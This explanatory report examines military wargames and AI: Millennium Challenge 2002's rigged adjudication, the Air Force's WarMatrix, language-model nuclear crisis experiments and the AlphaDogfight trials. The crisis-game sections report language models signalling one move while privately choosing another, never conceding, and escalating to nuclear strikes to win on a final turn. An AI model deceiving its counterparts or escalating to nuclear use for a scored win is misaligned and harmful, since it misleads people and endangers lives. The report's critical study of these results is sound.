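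The computer models also had a flaw in the way engineers had linked them, which helped Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from the air. When the naval expert learned of this, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. This was in effect a sensitivity analysis, and it showed that Red's success did not depend on the flaw. Other errors helped Blue, which fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have owned even if deliveries had begun a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's apparent success at missile defence.

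General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to refloat the fleet. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a commentary on the exercise, quotes his argument that reviving a player killed on the first day would provide thirteen more days of experiment, when the player would otherwise sit idle. The commentary adds that the fleet was mostly defenceless and would not normally have been where Red found it.

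Pace's argument is a good reason to restart the battle but a poor one to change the score, because organisers can record a defeat and then put the ships back. It also does not apply to the later restrictions. Van Riper's report gives the control group's reasons for those.

| What the control group did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few Blue staff and simulation operators for play around the clock |
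| Let Blue's forces deploy unopposed before play began | Blue could not revise its orders during that interval |
| Refused to let terrorists shoot down a Blue transport aircraft | The computer that handled the deployment had too little spare memory to change it |
| Took over the direction of Red's forces on 29 July | Blue was not ready for its landings, and the models had to match live events |
| Refused Red the use of chemical weapons | It did not suit the Red commander's character; later, Blue's response would have needed a higher security classification |
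| Told Red to script a surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not muster favourable odds and needed to focus its planning |

Several of these reasons are practical, and some have little to do with the concept under test. Real troops had set dates for their landings and parachute drops, so the simulated war had to reach the right point by then. To keep to this schedule, staff had Red's air-defence radars transmit so that Blue could strike them, and planned to switch off any that survived, as messages reproduced in Van Riper's report show.

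Air & Space Forces Magazine afterwards quoted Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air and space component, as saying that stealthy F/A-22 and B-2 aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. He may have been referring to other strikes, but stealth deserves little credit for the destruction of a radar that the control group had ordered to transmit.

Van Riper called the exercise "rigged" at the time, and Joint Forces Command conceded in its own postmortem that it had constrained Red's free play to the point where the end was scripted, and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. They disagreed about what the exercise could still show. The command called it the most realistic assessment of its concepts so far. Van Riper argued that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win, so analysts had to discount the results. The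 command's analysis plan had defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not mention rejecting it.

Van Riper's argument is stronger. Blue's staff may have learned a good deal from thirteen more days, but the organisers guaranteed Blue's victory, so it is not evidence for the concept that was supposed to produce it. Red's opening strike is also limited evidence, since it was a single attack on a badly placed fleet. Van Riper himself acknowledged that the models might have left Red with more troops on the islands than it should have had.

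### GE 26 and WarMatrix

The US Air Force now wants software to do more of the adjudication and to keep a record of it. It first used a system called WarMatrix operationally in the GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, a two-week event in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* lists more than 150 participants, including Pacific Air Forces leaders, planners from other services and allied countries, senior role players and technical experts. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time.

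WarMatrix connects existing combat models and data, and uses AI to speed up planning and analysis. Physics-based models informed the rulings at GE 26, and the Air Force says human judgement remained central to planning and adjudication. In January, Lawhead had described a different goal: "Instead of humans doing it, we can do it virtually". Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* advertise "100% Engagement Adjudication", with AFSIM, the service's established simulation software, generating the outcomes. These statements are consistent if the models decide each exchange of fire and people decide what it means for the campaign. To judge the results, a reader would need to know how often the umpires overruled the models and in whose favour, which was also the central issue in Millennium Challenge.

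The Air Force also claims that WarMatrix makes wargaming faster, more transparent and easier to audit. According to the slides, its users demonstrated a 70 to 80 per cent cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans. The baseline is unclear, because the slides give 12 to 18 months for an old-style wargame, while Lawhead spoke of six months to a year of preparation. A 75 per cent cut could therefore leave anything from six weeks to four and a half months. Faster preparation may not make a game more accurate.

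No outside evaluation of WarMatrix appears to have been published, so even the basic facts about GE 26 come only from the Air Force. Stassis, who covered the event for Military Times, relied on the Air Force's release. The Air Force had claimed "repeatable adjudication", but her report mentioned "repeat findings", which sounds stronger. Repeatable adjudication means that the same inputs produce the same ruling. If someone has entered five interceptions per ship and the true number is three, WarMatrix could repeat that error in every run.

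Some of the capabilities attributed to the system are ones the U.S. Air Force has only asked about. Its November 2025 request for information, *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design*, asked companies about simulations running up to 10,000 times faster than real time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reported this as up to 10,000 simulations for every decision. These are different measures. At 10,000 times real time, simulating one 24-hour move would take 8.64 seconds, and repeating it 10,000 times on a single machine would take a full day. The request also called for every entity in the simulation to be an "autonomous agent", meaning a piece of software that reacts to events in the game, so an aircraft represented by one is not necessarily an autonomous weapon.

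In the request, the Air Force also asked for sensitivity analysis, complete logs and a way for people to override the software's rulings, all of which would address weaknesses in adjudication. In April 2026, after GE 26, it told companies that it did not currently intend to ask for proposals. The development plan in the slides runs to 2032 and includes logistics, naval warfare, the electromagnetic spectrum and play against AI opponents, so the version used in March was probably far from the system the request described.

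On 30 November, officials were still describing AI's larger role as a plan. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a talk that day by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis. Niewood said the service would apply the same AI tools to the Blue and Red sides. He acknowledged that the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face, "is not something we really know how to incorporate", but suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

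His admission points to a limit of physics-based adjudication. A model may correctly calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but the result of the battle may depend on a commander who thinks the ship is somewhere else. Personas would also need reliable information about the enemy. Van Riper recounts that in 2002, control staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. Red had planned to use couriers, and signal lights at its airfields. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently than we do", and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to learn how they might use AI in war.

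## Language models as players in crisis games

The US Air Force's idea of using AI personas to stand in for commanders depends on how a language model behaves when making a commander's decisions. A large language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Researchers turn one into a player by writing a *prompt*, which describes the crisis, the model's role and the form its answer should take. In most such experiments, language models play every side. Since nobody has to attend, researchers can repeat the game as often as their budget allows, which makes it more like a simulation experiment than an ordinary wargame.

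### Two experiments from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which copies of one language model ran all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. Each game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times.

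The researchers scored actions by severity, from −2 for a de-escalating action to 60 for a nuclear one, so thirty de-escalating actions would offset one nuclear attack. The average score rose from start to finish for every model and every opening, though most of these increases could have been due to chance. A high score didn't require violence. GPT-4 never took a violent action when the story opened without an incident, but it still averaged 9.78.

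Rivera and colleagues describe nuclear attacks as rare, which is true as a share of all actions. With no opening incident, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. But its eight nations took nearly 600 actions in each simulation, so they averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions under any opening, while GPT-4-Base took about 20 per simulation.

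That experiment had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever the team advised, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The team then had to plan a response. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game, running each set-up 80 times.

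The rate at which GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the human teams' rate for 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the oldest model was the most similar to the human teams. But the count gives firing on a Chinese vessel the same weight as raising defence production, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire than the two newer models.

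Lamparth and colleagues told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in the teams' choices. The simulated players also made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the matter. Newer models may do better, but a designer can't assume that a model given a general's biography will decide as that general would.

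### The rules of Payne's nuclear tournament

The best-known experiment with language-model players is a tournament run by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, and reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

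Both sides move simultaneously. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next move, publicly signals an intended action, and privately chooses an actual one, which need not match the signal. Payne writes that the models "spontaneously attempt deception" and show self-awareness. However, the rules required each model to give a signal separate from its action, and to assess its own abilities, on every turn.

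The models choose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne numbers these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres), but shows the models only the descriptions, not the numbers. At 125, a side announces that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". At 350, it targets the opponent's forces and demands withdrawal. At 450, it carries out a tactical nuclear strike on a military target.

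The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets five points ahead wins outright. A side that shows restraint therefore loses territory unless its opponent does the same. Payne's one limit on this is that a threat to destroy cities gains no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon.

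### Thresholds crossed and concessions never made

Payne reports how often each model crossed certain thresholds as percentages. Each model filled 14 places in the tournament, because it took both sides when it played itself, so the percentages convert to these counts:

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
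| Tactical nuclear use or above (450+) | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above (850+) | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Opponents seldom backed down after a player crossed the tactical threshold. Payne's appendix lists 28 moves at 450 or above that the opponent had a chance to answer, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them.

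No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions (45 moves, or 6.9 per cent). Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models expect any concession to ruin their reputation.

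The design of the game may also explain why models never concede. A concession loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much, and the scenario texts discourage backing down. In the alliance scenario, models read that looking weak will cause a cascade of defections. In the first-strike scenario, they read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In a scenario about the survival of the regime, they read that "all options must be considered". A model that never concedes after reading this may simply be following its instructions. A researcher could test this by writing a scenario in which a small concession clearly benefits the player who makes it. Experienced officers could also play the original game, since nobody knows how often they would concede under these rules.

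### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games used open-ended scenarios that could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the tactical threshold on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and on all eight it played in games with deadlines. The average level of its moves was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with deadlines, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly differed between the two groups.

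In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

This reasoning suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one of them, players are told that they face annihilation unless they strike first, which could make a model escalate with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents, mostly Claude in open-ended games and Gemini in games with deadlines. Payne's appendix mentions a closer comparison within the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds that had no enforced deadline and escalated once there was one. He doesn't say how many early rounds there were.

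Deadlines also change the consequences of a nuclear strike. On the last turn of a winner-takes-all game, a strike can gain territory and the opponent has no turn left to retaliate. A model that strikes then may have understood the scoring very well, but it wouldn't necessarily recommend a strike to a government that would have to deal with the aftermath.

### Accidents that could only escalate

Payne added random accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a side chose a move at 125 or above, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher, depending on whether the risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The models assessed that risk with each forecast. Only the side that had the accident learned that the move was accidental. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

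Three games reached strategic nuclear war, two of them because of the accident rule. In one, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning at 950 and the rule raised it by one rung. In the other, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised them by three rungs. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

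Payne explains this in his main text and in several footnotes, but in four other footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, so a reader who checks one of GPT-5.2's most striking quotations against its footnote gets the wrong account. He is also inconsistent in the main text, where he claims that both Gemini and GPT "proved willing to reach 1000".

The accident rule also complicates Payne's findings on deception and victory. He presents the game with the limited strikes as one in which GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, and he summarises the decisive turn as "Signal 725, Action 1000". But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signalled, and the accident raised the action to 1000. If Payne calculated his deception figures from the altered moves, they count some accidents as deception. Both accidental wars also came on the final turn of games in which, by Payne's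 account, GPT-5.2 annihilated Gemini. Two of its six wins in games with deadlines therefore appear to have ended with moves it did not choose, although it might have won anyway.

Real accidents can escalate a conflict or restrain it, as when an order to fire doesn't arrive or a missile fails to launch. Payne's accidents only escalated, so they pushed the results toward escalation. They could turn a threat into an attack, because the rung above "Nuclear Threat" is a tactical nuclear strike. Payne doesn't report how many sides crossed the tactical threshold by accident.

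The rule did let him observe how models handle mistakes. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though he had prompted them to consider doing so. Models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of attributing other people's actions to their character when circumstances were the cause. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, because they saw only the opponent's escalated move and had no direct sign that it was an accident.

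### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Payne uses 95 per cent to describe two different things. In his overview of the results, he writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that tactical use was "less common". In his discussion of the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, he writes that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use".

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), repeats both meanings of the 95 per cent figure and adds a third. The headline applies the figure to nuclear signalling, and a quotation from Payne further down applies it to tactical use. The opening sentence describes the models as "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios, which is a stronger claim than the headline's because a side can signal merely by announcing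 that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

News outlets quickly picked up the figure. New Scientist, The Register, Common Dreams and Futurism were among the outlets that had run it by 27 February, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical Substack analysis that also points out the contradiction in the release. The tactical version also reached specialists such as League and Dawson, who wrote in a September summary of the research that Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations and that the literature predicted "near-universal nuclear use". The second claim doesn't fit Rivera and colleagues' results, in which two of the five models never used nuclear weapons.

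Both of Payne's claims can be true. His threshold table confirms the one about signalling. The tournament had 21 games with two players each, and in 41 of those 42 cases the player reached or passed the signalling threshold of 125. Both sides therefore signalled in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent.

The table is consistent with the claim about tactical use but doesn't prove it. Of the 42 sides in the 21 games, 32 reached 450 or above, so at least 16 games included such a side. At most 20 did, because neither side went above 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. Payne's figure of 95 per cent matches this maximum of 20 games. Confirming it would require the results of each game, which he has published online.

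Payne counts every move at 450 or above as crossing the threshold for tactical nuclear use, but two of these moves are threats, one to destroy major cities (850) and the other a final warning (950), so a side could cross the threshold without firing anything. Payne reports that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If any of those games ended without nuclear use, fewer games involved actual use than crossed the threshold.

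The share also depends heavily on whether one counts games, players or moves. Two sides moved on each of 329 turns, making about 658 moves. Payne's appendix counts 28 moves at 450 or above, excluding those on the last turn of a game. There were 42 last-turn moves, so the total at that level is at most 70.

| What someone might ask | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In how many games did both sides at least signal nuclear use? | 20 of 21 | 95% |
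| In how many games did at least one side reach 450 or above? | 16 to 20 of 21 | 76–95% |
| In how many places did a side reach 450 or above? | 32 of 42 | 76% |
| How many moves were at 450 or above? | 28 to 70 of about 658 | 4–11% |
| In how many games did a model deliberately choose strategic nuclear war? | 1 of 21 | 5% |

The counts by game matter most to a government worried about catastrophe, since one nuclear strike is enough to cause it. But none of these figures means that 95 per cent of AI systems would start a nuclear war, or that a model would recommend a strike 95 times out of 100. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

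### Game objectives or model disposition

League and Dawson expected their models to escalate because of earlier work by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues. But in their border crisis game, the models went no further than nuclear demonstrations until the designers gave one side an explicit objective, after which they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition.

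Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame models' escalation on their training text, which they describe as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and containing relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024, noting that scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate, but said the idea still needed testing.

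League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no assigned goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of picking them from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Payne's list could matter a good deal, because ten of its 30 options involve nuclear weapons and every model saw them on every turn.

Lamparth and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that objectives matter, because they compared briefings with and without the president's priorities. These were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't become more likely to fire, but they became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given more weight to protecting Americans, which came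 first, than to avoiding escalation, which came last. The priorities made no significant difference to the second move.

But the same instruction affected the models differently, so objectives cannot be the whole explanation. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities and ended in 16 turns. These are single games, but over ten runs per model with identical nations and goals, Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average escalation score was about twice GPT-4's.

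The theory about training text doesn't easily explain these differences either. Companies probably train their models on much of the same public text, which could explain a tendency that the models share but not why one escalates more than another. Later training may explain some of the difference. GPT-4-Base, which lacked this training, took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 took none. But the researchers also gave GPT-4-Base a shorter history of the game and expected it to follow instructions less precisely, so training may not be the only cause of that gap. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, but he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

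Researchers could separate these explanations by having several models play the same crisis with no stated goal, with the goal of winning the dispute and with the goal of avoiding war. They could run each version with and without a list of moves. If the goal changed how much every model escalated by a similar amount, that would favour League and Dawson's explanation. If some models escalated more than others whatever the goal, the models' dispositions would matter too. Testing Panda and Reddie's explanation would require changing the training, for example by training one copy of a model further on accounts of crises that governments defused.

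Changing the language of the prompt is an easier way to test the influence of training text, since the game stays the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English. It asks whether cultural associations in another language's training text could strengthen restraint, and its full title suggests trying Japanese. Such associations could come from Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Changing the language could also weaken restraint, because earlier research cited in the paper found that prompts in languages other than English can bypass a model's safety training. If a model behaved differently in two faithful translations of the same game, the objectives could not explain the difference.

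Another paper from August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), provides a standard set of tests for comparing models on proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. Arms control is a useful addition because it normally involves concessions, so a model's refusal to make them would be harder to attribute to the rules of a war game. The paper cites research showing that small changes in a prompt's format can alter a model's answers and that language models are unreliable at multiple-choice questions. Payne, Lamparth and Rivera all used lists of options, so rerunning their games with the options shuffled would be a simple check on their results.

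### From a game to a fielded system

Crisis games bear more directly on software that advises commanders or plans operations than on autonomous weapons. A language model that picks "Limited Nuclear Use" from a list doesn't search for a target or guide a missile, and its mistakes differ from those of a drone that confuses a bus with a truck. Even for advisory or planning software, each result comes from a specific version of a model, with its own prompt and game rules. A military product might use the same model with different instructions, further training, access to intelligence reports and limits on what it may do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that further training on classified military data would shift a model's preferences without guaranteeing its behaviour.

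In a real crisis, people would probably also review a model's choice before it took effect. Rivera and colleagues distinguish a model that advises officials from one that can act by itself, and they consider the first more likely for now. Their simulation and Payne's both tested the second, since the model's choices took effect without human review. Reviewers might catch a reckless recommendation, or they might come to rely on the software and approve its advice with little thought. Researchers could test this in a wargame by giving half of the human teams an AI adviser and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

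Still, a single game can disprove a sweeping claim, such as a company's statement that its model never recommends nuclear use. Payne cannot be sure that deadlines caused GPT-5.2's change of behaviour between scenarios, but the change shows testers that a model can look restrained in one set of scenarios and escalate in another. Estimating how often a fielded product would escalate is much harder. A defence ministry would have to rerun the games on the version it planned to buy, with the instructions and human checks it planned to use. It could start from the code published by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues.

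## Contests between people and AI in simulators and in aircraft

In a crisis game, a language model picks a move and the game's rules determine what follows. Software that flies a fighter has to move the controls many times a second, and each movement limits what the aircraft can do next. Engineers can directly measure how well such software flies by connecting it to a simulated or real aircraft.

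The testers still decide almost everything else about the contest. A program trained to shoot down other aircraft can aim better if the simulator gives it its opponent's exact position than if it has to rely on a radar that sometimes loses track. If the flight model lets it turn more tightly than the real aircraft can, it may learn manoeuvres that fail in the air. It will seem very capable against an opponent that flies in a straight line. If the rules don't penalise collisions, it may not learn to avoid them.

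### The rules of AlphaDogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, are a well-documented example. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held them as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that aims to increase trust in autonomous systems. ACE uses dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft, as its test problem. Eight teams, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each wrote a software "agent" to fly a simulated F-16.

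The most detailed accounts come from people who took part. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains the rules and how Lockheed's team trained its agent, which came second.

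| Part of the test | What AlphaDogfight used |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, plus the opponent's remaining "health", all without sensor error |
| Permitted actions | Moving the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, 50 times per simulated second |
| Flight model | JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an F-16 responds to its controls |
| Opponent | One other F-16 |
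| Weapon | A forward gun with a range of 500 to 3,000 feet |
| Ways to lose | Running out of health, or descending below 1,000 feet |
| Time limit | 300 seconds, after which the fight was a draw |

The flight model was the most realistic part of AlphaDogfight. In much of the earlier research, agents chose whole manoeuvres, such as "climb" or "turn", or flew in cruder simulators. AlphaDogfight's agents had to operate the controls directly, and could crash into the simulated ground if they flew badly.

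The gun was much simpler and fired no bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, within about one degree of straight ahead. The damage depended only on the distance *d* in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500

An agent therefore did one unit of damage a second at 500 feet, half a unit at 1,750 feet and none at 3,000. The formula has no term for ammunition or for the time a bullet takes to arrive, so an agent only had to keep its nose pointed at the other aircraft rather than aim ahead of it as a gunner would.

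This suited software that received exact positions and could correct its aim 50 times a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cross the gun's entire range in about 1.4 seconds, which is enough time for an agent to make about 70 corrections.

The aircraft would collide about 0.3 seconds later. The only safety limit Pope and colleagues list is the 1,000-foot floor. They mention no minimum distance between the aircraft and no penalty for a collision. Pilots practising in real aircraft must avoid hitting each other, so the simulator allowed the agents a riskier attack than a training flight would.

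### How the agents learned to fight

The strongest agents used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours those that earn more. A new agent that almost never points its aircraft at the enemy almost never scores, so it has little to learn from. DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies. Engineers can add points for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent (*reward shaping*), and can start the agent on easier fights (a *curriculum*).

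APL supplied training opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight at a fixed speed. Another chose a scripted response based on the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. APL's most advanced agent trained by *self-play*, fighting earlier versions of itself. Whenever it won often enough, the system saved a copy of it as a future opponent.

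Lockheed's agent consisted of three separately trained routines and a fourth program that chose between them ten times a second. One routine tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, as fighter pilots learn to do. The other two concentrated on shooting, one more aggressively than the other. Each routine took up to a month to train, and the fourth program took up to a week. The agent practised against thirty opponents as well as itself.

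The rewards strongly influenced the tactics. Lockheed's engineers rewarded the two shooting routines for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The engineers penalised the first routine, but not the shooting routines, for getting too close, and only when it was behind its opponent and might overshoot. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour, but the head-on attacks fitted the rules of the contest.

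Lockheed also found that running the agent on a different type of graphics processor could turn a win into a loss or the reverse. Given identical inputs, the same software produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between processor types. At 50 commands a second, these differences accumulated until the simulated aircraft drifted off course. The engineers suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the agent on rounded values to make its behaviour more consistent. An engineer who replaces the computer in a drone after testing may therefore need to repeat some of the tests, even if the code is the same.

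### Five fights against an F-16 pilot

Heron Systems, a small company that was not a traditional defence supplier, won the tournament, beating Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Its agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. They fought five times at varying altitudes, with neither side starting at an advantage. The agent won all five fights, mostly with accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane in which the aircraft were turning.

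Luck is unlikely to explain the pilot's five losses. A pilot with an even chance in each fight would lose all five in only one of 32 matches on average. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, so the result did not depend on something peculiar to Heron's software.

The test conditions are harder to rule out as an explanation for Heron's win. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset, and APL designed its display to give him information matching the agent's, including the opponent's range, altitude and closing speed. But he had to read the numbers and move his hands, while the agent received the data directly. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the eight agents, pointed out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality or use the head-on shots with which Heron won. The rules also happened to favour those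 shots. Banger survived longer in the fifth fight, which may mean that he was adapting to the unfamiliar conditions, but one fight is weak evidence.

Lockheed's agent beat a pilot 5–0 but lost some fights in the team's own tests. Before the final, the team ran the version it would submit in 100 fights against one of the agent's components, a conservative shooting routine. The full agent won 62 and lost 26. Many of these fights started with one side at a disadvantage, which would explain some of the losses.

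The result supports only the claim that the two best agents could beat expert pilots in a one-on-one gun fight in this simulator, with exact information about the opponent and no penalty for a collision. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes Justin Mock, DARPA's commentator at the event, as saying that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works". He credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability" and said that the trials did not settle whether AI pilots were viable.

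People often draw the broader conclusion that AI is now a better fighter pilot than a human. The Center for Public Integrity reported the result under the title "Machine beats man in air combat simulations". The papers also switch between claims about simulations and this broader claim. DeMay and colleagues write in their abstract that AI agents could "surpass the performance of human experts", but they mention "unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information" only near the end. A few paragraphs later they predict AI systems that "outthink, outmaneuver, and outperform conventional manned forces", although they expect these systems to work alongside people, not replace them.

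AlphaDogfight did not test most of what a fighter pilot does. Its agents never had to find an enemy, work out whether an aircraft was hostile, protect another aircraft or decide whether to fight. Dogfights are also no longer the main form of air combat. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), better weapons and sensors have gradually made fighting beyond visual range more common. DARPA chose dogfights because pilots have to master basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

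The organisers also did not try to measure how much of the agents' success came from better flying and how much from better information. They could have repeated the matches with small errors and delays in the opponent's reported position, or with a rule against passing within 500 feet. If the agents had kept winning, the broad claim would be easier to believe. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information among the improvements they wanted to make to the simulator next.

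Before the final, Dan Javorsek, a DARPA official who also co-wrote the Lockheed paper, said that the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whoever won (DARPA, 2020). A livestream with commentators suited that aim, and it had over 440,000 YouTube views by the time DeMay and colleagues wrote. But viewers may trust the software more after a 5–0 win without learning when it will fail.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

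ACE next had to test whether agents could fly a real aircraft. The original plan was to start with small uncrewed aircraft and progress to a full-sized jet, and Johns Hopkins APL at one stage expected AI to fly an L-39 jet trainer against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. The programme moved to a full-sized jet sooner, using a different aircraft. In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

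The X-62A is unusually well suited to this work because it can imitate how other aircraft fly, and engineers can change its control software in minutes. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that pilots sometimes tested agents from ACE and from a second programme, AACO, within hours of each other. The agents flown that December came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, according to DefenseMirror's *DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Controls F-16 in Flight* (2023). EpiSci and PhysicsAI had also competed in AlphaDogfight.

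The early flights used a real F-16, but its adversaries and weapons were simulated. The flights could show whether an agent that had learned on a flight model could control the actual aircraft, which bends, vibrates and responds slightly differently from the model, but not whether the agent would hit a target.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. In a video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, an Air Force officer explains that the testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes a little over a second to cover. That distance is four times the minimum range of AlphaDogfight's gun, so the live encounters did not reproduce the closest attacks the simulator had allowed.

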